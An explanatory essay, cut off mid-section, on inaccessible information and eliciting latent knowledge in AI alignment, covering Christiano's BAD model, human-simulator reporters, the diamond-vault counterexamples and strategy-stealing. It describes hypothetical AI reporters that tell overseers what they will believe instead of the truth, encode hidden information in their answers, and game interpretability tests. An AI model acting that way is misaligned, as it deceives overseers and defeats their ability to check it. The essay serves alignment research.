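# Inaccessible information: when simple predictors fail on the questions people care about

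## What a model can know that its overseers cannot check

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, inaccessible information means facts that a trained model may represent and use in its predictions, but that its developers can neither check themselves nor rely on the model to report. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) introduced the idea with a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Developers can compare each prediction with what Alice actually says and train the model on the result, so Christiano calls her remarks accessible. To predict them well, the model may build a detailed representation of her thoughts, which he calls inaccessible because the model outputs only remarks and its training has not equipped it to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" Developers can get at that knowledge only indirectly,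 for instance by asking what Alice would say under different conditions.

Here, a model "knows" a fact if some internal state tracks the fact and the model's outputs depend on that state. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave a model short stories in which two characters each fill a container, sometimes without seeing what the other does, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. They then copied internal activations from the model's run on one story into its run on another. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying activations from the middle layers redirected the model to a different place in the story, so that it answered with whichever drink was there, while copying activations from later layers carried over the drink itself. The model evidently binds each character to an object and its contents, and its answer depends on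 that binding. The researchers could check every answer because they had written the stories, but nobody has a script like that for Alice.

### Predictors, loss and priors

A predictor is a model whose training rewards it for matching what people later observe. Its developers collect inputs $x_i$ with observed outcomes $y_i$, choose a loss function $\ell$ that measures how far an output falls from the outcome, and adjust the model $f$ to reduce the average

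$$L(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This formula depends only on a model's outputs. Two models with quite different internals get the same loss if their outputs agree on the $n$ examples, however much they disagree elsewhere. Many such models exist for any finite dataset, so the data alone can't determine which one training finds, or how the trained model answers new questions. That also depends on the learning method's prior, or inductive bias, which is its preference among models that fit equally well. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains the prior's role through the "no free lunch" theorem. If any function could have produced the data, no learning algorithm beats another on average, so each algorithm does well only on the functions it favours. Christiano's argument assumes that training favours the simplest model, meaning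 the one with the shortest description.

Experiments on planetary orbits show how a prior affects what a network learns. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next position of a simulated planet. They varied how many past positions the network could see, then tested which physical quantities a simple linear readout could recover from its internals. They scored the readout by $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, where 1 is perfect. With 100 past positions, the readout recovered the geometry of the ellipse almost exactly (about 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). With two past positions, the pattern reversed, and the readout recovered force almost exactly (about 0.999). This one design choice determined whether the network fitted curves, as Kepler did,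 or computed forces, as Newton did. The curve-fitting network also had the lower prediction error, so a developer selecting for accuracy alone would have discarded the network that represented force more precisely.

An overseer is whatever checks a model's answers and supplies its training signal. For predictions about orbits, it can be a log of telescope readings, while for advice, software or research it is usually a person, perhaps with AI assistance. Research on scalable oversight tries to keep supervision reliable when the system knows more than its overseer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two slightly different definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) asked how to make good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) asked how to supervise systems that may outperform people at the task. More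 reviewers would ease the first problem but might not help with the second, if no reviewer can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) takes the second view, describing protocols by which a weaker system reliably supervises a stronger one. Inaccessible information is a reason to doubt that such protocols can always exist.

### Two routes to accessibility

Christiano defines accessible information through two mechanisms. Under the first, a fact is accessible if the overseer can check it directly, given other accessible information. Experiments let the overseer check more facts. An overseer who can run randomised trials can test, at least statistically, a claim about what Alice would do if someone offered her a job, but not a claim about what she would do in circumstances that nobody can create.

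The second mechanism is transfer. Suppose the overseer can check $X$, and training finds the simplest model that provides $X$. That model will probably output other things as well, and if $Y$ is among them, $Y$ is accessible even though no one checked it.

Accessible information is then the smallest set closed under both mechanisms. One can build this set in rounds, starting with what the overseer observes. Each round adds whatever the information so far makes checkable, then whatever else the simplest model of all of it provides. The process ends when a round adds nothing, and everything left over is inaccessible. The set must be the smallest one to exclude claims that can be checked only against each other. If an auditor's honesty is checkable only from the accounts, and the accounts only from the auditor's report, a set containing both would be closed, but building up from observations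 would add neither.

Transfer has to be correct to count. In an exchange with readers, Christiano gave the weight of Neptune as an example: a model that answers "100 kg" has produced an output, but the weight remains inaccessible. He also sketched a version that he called more formal but less correct. Treat each question as a function $f$ from possible worlds to answers, let $w$ be the actual world, and let $R(f)$ be an encoding of the question that a model can take as input. Now take the simplest function $g$ that answers every accessible question correctly, so that $g(R(f))=f(w)$ for all of them. A further question $f^*$ is accessible by transfer if some input $r^*$ exists for which

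$$g(r^*)=f^*(w).$$

This condition guarantees that a true answer is somewhere among the model's outputs. But as one reader objected, it doesn't give the overseer a way to recognise that answer, because a wrong transfer may look the same from outside. Information that arrives by the second route can therefore be accessible without being verified.

### Three of Christiano's pairs

Christiano lists ten pairs of questions, each setting a plausibly accessible fact beside a plausibly inaccessible one. One pair is "What's on my financial statement?" and "How much money do I really have?" Anyone can check the first answer by reading the statement. The second depends on who controls the account and on what would happen if the owner tried to spend the money. Spending some of it tests only that part, leaving the rest and any hidden debts untested. A good predictor of statements might well track the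 bank's ledger, and transfer can work as long as the statement is accurate, because one number answers both questions. But if someone has falsified the statement, which is when the owner most needs to know the real amount, transfer fails because training favours the falsified figure that the owner will see.

The second pair contrasts whether an argument is convincing with whether it is correct. Developers can show arguments to readers and record their verdicts, so persuasiveness is accessible. The correctness of a short proof is accessible too, because a reader can check each step. For a long argument that rests on many judgements, readers may be able to establish only that it convinced them. A model trained on their verdicts may represent the flaws they miss, because this information helps it predict who will be persuaded. But it is still trained to predict the readers' verdicts, including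 the mistaken ones.

Long-term forecasts are the least settled case. An overseer can check a forecast about tomorrow by waiting a day. If training ends within the year, the overseer cannot directly check a year-long forecast about a new situation, and has to rely on the model's skill at next-day forecasts transferring to longer ones. If the simplest next-day predictor were a full physical simulation, running it for longer might also predict the year. A predictor made of short-range regularities could fail over the longer span. Christiano called such transfer "kind of dicey" and said he did not know whether long-term predictions are accessible or inaccessible.

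### The last mile

A model that predicts what Alice says may already do nearly all the work needed to describe her thoughts. It would only need extra machinery to turn its internal representation into a readable answer, which Christiano calls the "last mile". This machinery makes the model's description longer without improving any checkable prediction, so a simplicity prior favours models without it.

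In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) develop the idea with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. They imagine that the predictor first works out what is happening in the room and then renders the video. A second output, called the reporter, could branch off after the first stage and answer questions in words. Suppose the predictor represents the world as a list of what occupies each position $(x,y,z)$, while people think in categories such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The reporter must search the list for the diamond and sort its position into one of those categories. A short program could do this, but predicting the footage doesn't require it, so training on footage alone wouldn't favor models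 that contain it.

In the orbit experiments, the network that saw two past positions encodes force but outputs only coordinates. Liu and colleagues note that an automated physicist would need an additional interpreter to turn the encoding into a law. They could fit a linear readout to the force because they already knew its value at every point. People who didn't know Newtonian mechanics would have no such labels. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) imagines a world of such people who do have machine learning. They could train a model to describe the hidden laws of planetary motion, but they could reward a description only for being succinct and plausible, which a false description can also be.

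Researchers have sometimes extracted knowledge that a model does not state. AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess by playing itself, outputs moves and evaluations but no explanations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from its internals, some of which may go beyond what human players knew, and taught them to four top grandmasters through example positions. All four got better at solving such positions. People could therefore learn chess knowledge that AlphaZero's outputs did not explain, though extracting it took a purpose-built method. Researchers could also use chess positions to test whether the grandmasters had learned anything, and they have no such test for Alice's thoughts.

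### Ignorance, cost and questions without answers

It is easy to mistake a model's ignorance for inaccessible knowledge. Flint presumed that an accurate predictor of the planets had in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics, since that is the most compact way to predict them. A commenter called this unrealistic because people had predicted the positions of stars since ancient times without Newtonian mechanics. Vafa and colleagues later tested the idea on a network of 109 million parameters trained on ten million simulated orbit sequences. Its predictions reached an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on orbits outside its training data. They then trained it further to output gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula omitted distance and made force depend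 on a cosine of a cosine of a single mass.

That network apparently hadn't learned Newton's law, so no interpreter could have extracted it. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the earlier experiment's splitting each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, which distorted the network's map of space and therefore of distance. After they fixed this, the network still fitted ellipses until they limited how much of the past it could use.

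The result affects how much we can infer from accurate prediction. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor which correctly forecasts footage from a tampered camera must in some sense "know" about the tampering. That inference is stronger than Flint's, because tampering changes what the camera shows, whereas a model can predict an orbit from its shape without representing force. But accuracy alone shows only that the model has learned enough for the task, which may not include the fact people want to ask about.

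A fact can be accessible even when checking it is difficult and expensive. Christiano counts a fact as checkable if the overseer can test it even once during training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented a model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems and warned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. But an expert can establish it, so by Christiano's standard the correctness of a proof is accessible even if a specialist needs a month to verify it.

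For some questions, there may also be no information to access. One reader of Christiano's essay suggested that "What is Alice thinking?" has no unique answer, in which case the problem is in the question. This seems right for some of his examples, since thoughts are vague, and so is the "real" value of a company's patents. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose facts that avoid this difficulty, such as whether a diamond is in a vault. Whether a camera shows what is in the room has a definite answer, and a model could still fail to give it.

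### Where the definition is loose

Christiano presented the definition as informal, and its borderline cases matter to anyone who wants to test it. The once-in-training rule sorts facts into checkable and uncheckable, though some facts are much harder to check than others. A fact that an overseer can verify only once, with great effort, may supply too little signal to shape a model's behaviour.

"Simplest" is even less precise. A short description in one programming language may be long in another, and neural network training does not search for short descriptions anyway. In the orbit results, changing a network's context length changed which facts were easy to recover from its internals. This suggests that a fact could be accessible by transfer under one training method but inaccessible under another that uses the same data.

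Better tools also expand what overseers can check. In August 2026 OpenAI published proofs of ten long-open results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the mathematical arguments to the company's AI system. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten came with certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and that none of the certificates left a step unproven. A program can now do much of the checking for these arguments, though someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the intended theorem. Arguments about whom to trust or which policy will work have no comparable formal version.

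Other tools examine the model's internals. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. One oracle named a secret word that the other model had been trained to hint at but never say. An oracle's answers also need checking, because it is itself a trained model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training oracles on activations from such word-hiding models can give them blind spots for particular concepts instead of making them better readers. The researchers could detect the blind spots because they knew the secret words. An overseer who did not know them would have had more trouble telling whether the oracle had missed something or the model was hiding nothing.

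### The two claims at stake

Christiano makes two claims. The first is that training may fail to produce an honest reporter, a model that answers from its own picture of the world, because a model that gives whatever answer will score best can do equally well on everything the overseer checks. The second is that this failure may handicap AI agents working for human interests. If people care about inaccessible facts and such facts confer a competitive advantage, agents whose goals need only accessible quantities could outcompete them. The first claim could be true without the second. Honest reporting might be hard to train while accessible proxies remain good enough to compete with, in which case people would lose insight but not control.

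## Why training on checkable answers may not teach honest reporting

Christiano compares three models, which he labels $M$, $M^*$ and BAD, to argue that training may fail to produce an honest reporter. $M$ answers only accessible questions, such as what Alice will say next. $M^*$ has all of $M$'s machinery plus what it needs to describe what she is thinking. $M^*$ is the honest reporter that developers want, but it is more complex than $M$ by the definition of inaccessibility, so a simplicity prior alone would select $M$. Developers therefore need a training objective on which $M$ does worse.

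Developers can find such an objective fairly easily by asking "Is Alice actually happy?" and penalising answers that are implausible or contradict one another. $M$ fails this test because it lacks the extra machinery needed either to invent a coherent story about Alice's feelings or to report the true one.

BAD passes. Let $L(x,y)$ be the loss for giving answer $y$ to input $x$. It penalises false answers where the overseer can check, and implausible or inconsistent ones elsewhere. The overseer has to compute $L$ during training, so its value is accessible, and $M$ can be used to predict it. BAD takes that prediction, $\hat L$, for each possible answer and gives the answer with the lowest:

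$$\mathrm{BAD}(x)=\arg\min_{y}\hat L(x,y).$$

In effect, it replaces the question about Alice with a question about the overseer, namely which answer the person asking would find most believable. If the predictions are accurate, then for every input

$$L\big(x,\mathrm{BAD}(x)\big)\le L\big(x,M^*(x)\big),$$

because $M^*$'s answer is among those that BAD chose from. Where the overseer can check, the best-scoring answer is normally the true one, and BAD gives it. The two models differ where the overseer would accept something false, and there the loss gives $M^*$ no advantage.

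A weak model would predict the loss badly, so BAD might do worse than $M^*$. Christiano expected this protection to disappear by the time models understood the world about as well as people do. He also granted that consistency checks and long answers complicate the argument, and he thought there was a reasonable chance of finding a solution through one of its gaps. But if the loss can't distinguish the two models, the choice between them depends on the prior, and BAD may well be simpler because it needs only a description of the substitution, while $M^*$ needs a translator.

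### The naive training strategy

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano applied this reasoning to a plan that many researchers would try first. Developers train one system both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer a wide range of questions about the world. They train it to answer questions using people's answers to questions that people can answer reliably. Then they ask it questions that people can't answer. If the system bought a stock because it inferred from a month of talks between executives that a merger was coming, they want it to tell them about both the merger and the talks.

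The plan works if "answer honestly, as well as you can" is a natural rule for the system to learn from the easy questions. After seven years of talking with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of those optimistic about alignment expected some strategy to produce this kind of generalisation. But many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. He differed from them mainly over method, since he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

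He gave two reasons why the system might learn the instrumental policy instead. One is that some errors in the labels are predictable. If reviewers of security footage occasionally press the wrong key, no policy can predict the error, so it hurts every policy equally. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly for the same reason, such as counting a mannequin in a dark lobby as a guard. Training then penalises a system that correctly reports what is in the lobby and favours one that predicts the reviewers' answers.

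The other reason applies even if every label is correct. When the loss measures agreement with human answers, the instrumental policy is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would answer. A system that trades or negotiates has to predict people anyway, so it may already contain most of the machinery for this. Honest reporting may require new machinery to translate the system's own picture of the world into language.

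### Counting in bits

Suppose a system already models people. A human simulator, which uses this model to answer questions, needs 200 extra bits of description. An honest reporter, which translates the system's own picture of the world, needs 2,000, or 1,800 more than the simulator. Under a simplicity prior that halves a model's probability for each additional bit, the odds against the honest reporter start at $2^{1800}$ to 1.

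Labels can change those odds. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and 1% of labels are wrong at random, so each model gives a 99% probability to a label that matches its own answer. Where the two models agree, a label doesn't favour either of them. Where they disagree and the label is correct, the honest reporter gave that label a probability of 0.99 and the simulator gave it 0.01. The odds shift towards honesty by a factor of 99, which is worth

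$$\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.01}=\log_2 99\approx 6.6\ \text{bits}.$$

Dividing 1,800 by this figure (6.63 before rounding) gives about 271.5, so 272 such labels, a tiny number compared with most training sets, would erase the simulator's lead.

Finding a source for these labels is difficult. If they come from the same people whom the simulator predicts, its answers match theirs by construction. Apart from random noise, the two models then disagree only where those people are wrong, and every such label moves the odds 6.6 bits in the simulator's favour. With one predictable mistake per thousand labels, a million labels would contain a thousand mistakes, and the simulator's lead would grow from 1,800 bits to about 8,400.

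A better source of labels might correct most of these mistakes and repeat the rest. Each repeated mistake would cancel a correct label, so if the source repeated 20% of the mistakes, developers would need about 450 labels on which the models disagree. They would need about 1,360 if it repeated 40%, and no number would be enough if it repeated 50%.

The starting gap depends heavily on what the system already contains. If it had no model of people and needed 5,000 bits to build one, the simulator would take 5,200 bits and honest reporting would start with a 3,200-bit advantage. Real training also doesn't count bits. It uses gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps that reduce its loss, and nobody knows how closely its bias toward certain solutions tracks description length. The example shows which way each kind of label pushes, but not how strongly it pushes in a real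 network.

### Looking for better labels

Labels that favour honesty have to come from someone who knows more than the person being simulated. Christiano and colleagues considered several candidates, using their example of the AI system that guards a diamond. The system's planner searches for actions whose predicted camera footage looks good to people, and some of the plans it finds are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might protect the diamond, while another replaces it with a fake or tampers with the camera, and the predicted footage could look equally good.

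"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show which depend on which, and which can be used to calculate how likely each unobserved fact is. Its honest reporter, the "direct translator", converts the predictor's variables into the human's. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage. Developers train the reporter on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened, and both reporters answer correctly on these scenes. If a stronger AI later hides a theft too well for anyone to notice, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

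Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that strategy would produce the wrong reporter. One coherent counterexample defeats a strategy, even if the world it describes is unlikely. The counterexample must involve a model that understands a plain question, knows the right answer and gives an unmistakably wrong one.

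The builder first proposes having a person operate the vault by hand, try to fool a colleague who is watching, and then label what happened. If the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities, the operator knows which one the plan exploited, while the observer may have checked for three others. The operator can therefore correctly label scenes that an ordinary observer would get wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter matches the operator's labels but would still miss an attack that relies on something no human knows, such as a property of transistors that lets the AI corrupt the computer's memory under apparently normal conditions.

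The builder could then use AI assistants to help people learn about transistors. But gradient descent and human science acquire knowledge in different ways, and either could be more efficient for a given subject. Training a network to predict how a protein folds may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why. With comparable resources, the assistants might never teach people everything the predictor has learned.

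In the bit example, suppose it takes 300 more bits to turn the original simulator into one that also predicts these improved labels. The upgraded simulator overtakes the original after 46 labels that the original gets wrong. Because the upgraded simulator agrees with the honest reporter on every label, the honest reporter stays 1,500 bits behind, however many more labels of this kind developers collect.

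A more speculative proposal is to search for whatever change to the human's Bayes net would best predict the footage, and have people adopt it. That would close the gap in knowledge, but the best-predicting net might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people could use it to label only the footage itself. Christiano and colleagues identify this mismatch between world-models as a central difficulty. They mention an AI that thinks in atoms where people think in solid objects, and one that forecasts society from principles that never refer to individuals' beliefs. They worry most about a messier mismatch, in which the AI's internal categories aren't recognisable as abstractions at all. They conclude that better data wouldn't be enough and that training would also need some built-in preference for the direct translator.

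### Charging for computation

One way to build in such a preference is to penalize the reporter for something besides its mistakes, such as the amount of computation it uses. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to reconstruct what a person would infer from the whole video, while the direct translator may be able to look up something the predictor has already worked out. A penalty on computing time could therefore favor honest reporting.

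The counterexample is a very large predictor. If its Bayes net has $10^{13}$ variables and the location of the diamond depends on many of them, looking up the location takes a lot of computation. The computation needed to simulate a person depends on that person's Bayes net, which doesn't grow with the predictor. For a large enough predictor, simulating the person could take less computation than the lookup.

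The weakness of this counterexample is that perfect inference is sometimes extremely hard, even in a human's model of the world. On such questions the simulator might need a lot of computation, while the direct translator could reuse the predictor's results. Developers would need a training set with many questions that are hard for the simulator but not for the translator. Asking about an encrypted message wouldn't work, since it might be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out such a dataset, and they considered this approach much more promising than their earlier ones.

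They also considered penalizing the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it uses. Facts about the diamond should appear in that computation before the footage that depends on them, so the direct translator could stop early while the simulator would need the complete video. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show an undisturbed diamond and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the human is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that the human will believe so can therefore answer "safe" before the direct translator has an answer.

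### Checking for consistency

Another proposal compares a reporter's answers across many scenes. Suppose two scenes have almost identical actions and footage, but the tampering is visible only in the first. A human simulator would report tampering only in that scene. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, but a person who read them together might notice that the reporter mentions only visible tampering. To avoid detection, a dishonest reporter would have to predict how each answer will look beside its answers to other inputs, without being told which inputs the overseer will choose, so answering honestly might be easier.

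The breaker replies with a reporter that optimises for looking consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. In practice, people often have several consistent stories and prefer the simple one, or the one whose assumptions have worked before. It is less clear whether cheating would be easy. The checks depend mainly on the human's model of the world, so passing them might not get harder as the predictor grows. They called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

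The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes one proposal for enforcing consistency that came from a public contest. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, and the center also devised the vault example.) A robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, but the human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise reporters whose answers jump like this when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

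But a small change in the predictor's state can correspond to a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences, adding the word "not" to one of them barely changes the state but reverses the sentence's meaning. An honest reporter's answers would also have to change sharply, and the penalty could be larger for it than for the simulator.

### Rewarding dependence on the predictor's state

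Other contestants used the fact that a human simulator ignores anything that doesn't show up in the footage. The footage could be identical in a world where the diamond is safe and one where thieves have taken it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The simulator would then give the same answers in both worlds, but the direct translator's answers would differ because the predictor's internal state differs. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with that state.

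A reporter can earn this reward without reporting honestly. It can use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the footage, then answer as though that world were real. Its answers would depend on the predictor's state but convey nothing about what that state represents.

A stricter version rewards answers for being useful to a second AI, such as one that tries to guess the predictor's internal activations. Random answers should help little if the second AI has limited computing power. But the reporter could hide information in its choice of wording. If developers restrict it to short answers and check them against each other, it might still encode information in its answers about details the footage does not settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Developers could exclude questions about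 the Moon, but in the scenes that matter, the footage also does not settle whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

### What the counterexamples establish

The contest drew 197 proposals. The center awarded 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of \$1,000, for a total of \$274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples that the center had already published. The center then offered a new counterexample to each family of winners. Some of the new counterexamples required stronger assumptions than the earlier ones. The code about tampering, for instance, works only if a reporter can efficiently encode information in its choice of possible world. Most proposals explored approaches that the center had already considered, so they were less independent than their number might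 suggest.

The counterexamples show only that these strategies could fail. The builder and breaker were looking for a guarantee, and in the 2021 report Christiano put the chance that one is possible at perhaps 50%. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback which depends only on an agent's behaviour cannot provide one. A developer might settle for a method that usually works. In *Strongly disagree that this reward signal is necessary or sufficient to solve ELK*, one commenter asks what rules out a system that becomes honest because its rewards for honesty are usually correct. The vault example does not rule this out. In the bit example, usually correct labels fail because the simulator is assumed to be simpler and the remaining errors predictable, but either assumption could be false for a real network.

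### When the model already uses human language

The simplicity argument looks weakest for language models. The predictor in the vault example was trained on video, so it has to learn a translator from scratch. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing and probably represents diamonds and thefts in something like human terms. If its representation of a missing diamond already influences the words it produces, honest reporting might take little extra machinery. If the translator in the bit example took 150 bits instead of 2,000, honest reporting would be the simpler option by 50 bits.

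But the same training also makes the human simulator simpler to specify. A language model first learns to predict what a person would write, so using that ability to answer questions may take far fewer than 200 bits. Both policies would then need few bits, and nobody has measured how many, so simplicity no longer clearly favours either. I expect honesty to do best on facts that people often discuss, since the training data contains many true statements about them. That helps less with a subject like protein folding, where the model may have learned things that nobody has put into words.

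Christiano and colleagues left the question open. They thought language models might think mostly in human concepts, but that some of their reasoning might be alien and have no short explanation. As models surpass people, it could become harder to tell whether a model is expressing its own beliefs or predicting what a person would say. A few months before the 2021 report, Christiano had proposed an experiment to find out which of these behaviors training produces.

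### Whether dishonesty takes more work

Christiano raised another objection to his own argument. BAD seems wasteful, because it works out what is true and then what to say. A model that reported the truth could skip the second step. If training favoured models that use less computation as well as models with shorter descriptions, that saving might be enough to make it produce the honest model.

One reader replied that an honest model also has a second step, because it must decide which of many true statements to make, how precisely, and with what caveats. Both policies therefore need some idea of what the person asking wants to know. This means the honest model saves less work, but it may still save some because it chooses only among true statements.

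The vault example is a bigger problem for the objection, because a human simulator can answer without first extracting the truth about the diamond. The predictor has to compute what happens in the room to produce the footage, whichever reporter developers attach to it, so only the reporter's own computation differs. If the footage plainly shows a diamond on a pedestal, predicting that a viewer will believe the diamond is there takes almost no computation, while identifying which of the predictor's variables represent the real diamond might take a great deal.

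Christiano also thought that selecting models for speed instead of simplicity would make them less competitive, because he considered the preference for simple models important to how well they perform. He thought that selecting for speed might still help in combination with other methods.

### Search, design and looking inside

In his *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint read the argument more broadly, as a case against black-box search. In this approach, developers define a large space of possible models, score each model's behaviour, and search for one that scores well. Flint compared it to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of every shape and another sends back only a score. The method works when good results are easy to recognise, but honesty about uncheckable facts is hard to recognise, so Flint argued that developers need to look inside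 a model to check that it reports what it has found. He also wanted more AI systems to be designed the way engineers design aeroplanes and microwaves.

Christiano agreed that the success of design in other fields was encouraging, but said that search was badly outperforming design in AI. He was more hopeful that AI systems with large amounts of computing power might eventually do the designing. In the meantime, he saw his job as preparing for a world that relies on search, and said he would turn to design if search came to look hopeless enough.

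A commenter pointed out a limit to design that seems hard to avoid. Even if engineers understand every part of a system when they switch it on, the system still has to learn. Once it has read a book, it contains ideas that nobody put there by hand, and the engineers are again dealing with the product of a search process. Flint replied that he wanted design to help construct the basic architecture, and that a good architecture would very likely still use search to understand the world. That leaves his other suggestion, looking inside the system, as the way to deal with what it learns.

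### True answers under a false interpretation

Reading a predictor's internal state requires deciding what its variables mean, and human labels may not settle that. *ELK Thought Dump*, a set of notes on the vault problem, treats semantics, the ascribing of meaning, as central to the problem. A reporter could read the predictor's variables accurately and still assign them the wrong meanings. Suppose the vault has a pressure sensor under the pedestal, and the reporter treats "the diamond is on the pedestal" as referring to the predictor's variable for the sensor reading. The sensor works in every training scene, so every answer matches its label. When a thief replaces the diamond with a stone of equal weight, the reporter still answers that the diamond is there.

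This reporter doesn't model what a person would believe, so it isn't a human simulator. It might even detect a hacked camera that would fool a person. It also passes the test of whether its answers depend on the predictor's state. Its answers are true if "diamond on the pedestal" means "weight on the sensor", but nobody asking the question means that.

More labels quickly eliminate accidental matches. If a predictor has a million yes-or-no variables, and each has an even, independent chance of matching any given label, about 30 irrelevant variables will match 15 labels in a row. With 40 labels, the expected number falls to about one in a million. But a reporter can also combine variables, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast. More labels also won't eliminate a variable like the sensor reading, which matches because the sensor is usually right about the diamond, unless they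 include scenes where the sensor is wrong. Developers would have to think of those scenes and know what happened in them.

Developers could instead test an interpretation by changing the predictor's internal variables. If a variable represents the diamond, setting it to indicate that the diamond is gone should alter the rest of the predicted scene as removing the diamond would. One prize-winning proposal made this test part of training. Developers would find the smallest change to the predictor's state that reverses one of the reporter's answers, rerun the predictor's computation from that point, and ask a person whether the reporter's other answers still make sense.

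The Alignment Research Center answered with a counterexample, a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor's state. As long as that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and answers as a person would under that supposition. Altering this part can be a smaller change than editing the predictor's actual representation of the diamond, so the search for the smallest change would find it first. The reporter's answers would then look sensible to the person checking them, even though the test never changed the representation of the diamond.

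## How inaccessible facts could put aligned agents at a disadvantage

Christiano's second claim is that without AI systems that honestly report what they know, people could lose much more than insight, because AI agents with other goals could make fuller use of their knowledge than aligned agents could. The loss would be mostly limited to insight if AI systems could serve people well without explaining themselves. An investor, for example, may be content with a fund manager who can't put her reasons into words, as long as the money is there when he wants it.

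The competition in this argument is between AI systems that serve different goals, so it hardly matters whether people can work as fast as machines. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the work serves the parents' values. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive once AI matures, but human values could still compete if capable AI systems acted on them.

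### Strategy-stealing

Christiano's reason for thinking that they might is named after a proof about games. In some two-player games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move on the board can never hurt. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy in such a game. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

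*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies this idea to competition between people and AI systems. The assumption is that people can turn any good plan for shaping the long-term future into a plan for acquiring flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later. Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, competing against an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both can gather resources in exactly the same way, and they behave differently only at the end, when the AI makes paperclips.

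If the assumption holds, people don't need better AI than their rivals have. For example, an AI with goals that nobody else shares might be one of a hundred parties with equal resources. If each of the other 99 can match whatever it does, it can't pull ahead and should end up with about 1% of the total, leaving the rest for people.

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano restates the assumption in terms of plans. For every plan $A$ that an AI could use to bring about an arbitrary outcome, there should be a plan $A^*$ that gets people what they want in the long term without weakening them in the short term. If most people build AI systems that carry out plans like $A^*$, those that carry out plans like $A$ will not outcompete them.

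The proof about games shows what a perfect player could achieve, but not which moves she should make. Similarly, $A^*$ may exist without anyone being able to pick it out from the other plans that an AI proposes. Christiano worries that "$A$ leads to paperclips" could be accessible while "$A^*$ leads to human flourishing" is not. Developers could then train an AI to find plans like $A$, because they could score its attempts, but they couldn't reliably score plans like $A^*$. They would need either to gain access to the second kind of fact or to make sure that nobody acts on the first.

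Christiano thinks inaccessible information becomes a safety problem when three conditions all hold. First, people care about inaccessible facts. Second, agents that ignore these facts lose out to agents that take them into account. Third, some agents can use the facts to gain influence, for instance because they pursue a long-term goal that is itself accessible. If only the first two hold, people miss an opportunity, but no rival can exploit it.

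### Why people care about facts they cannot check

Someone who wanted only accessible things could ask an AI how to get them. Christiano's example is a person who cares only about living as long as possible. If an AI could accurately predict and report life expectancy, this person could ask which actions lead to the longest life and then take them.

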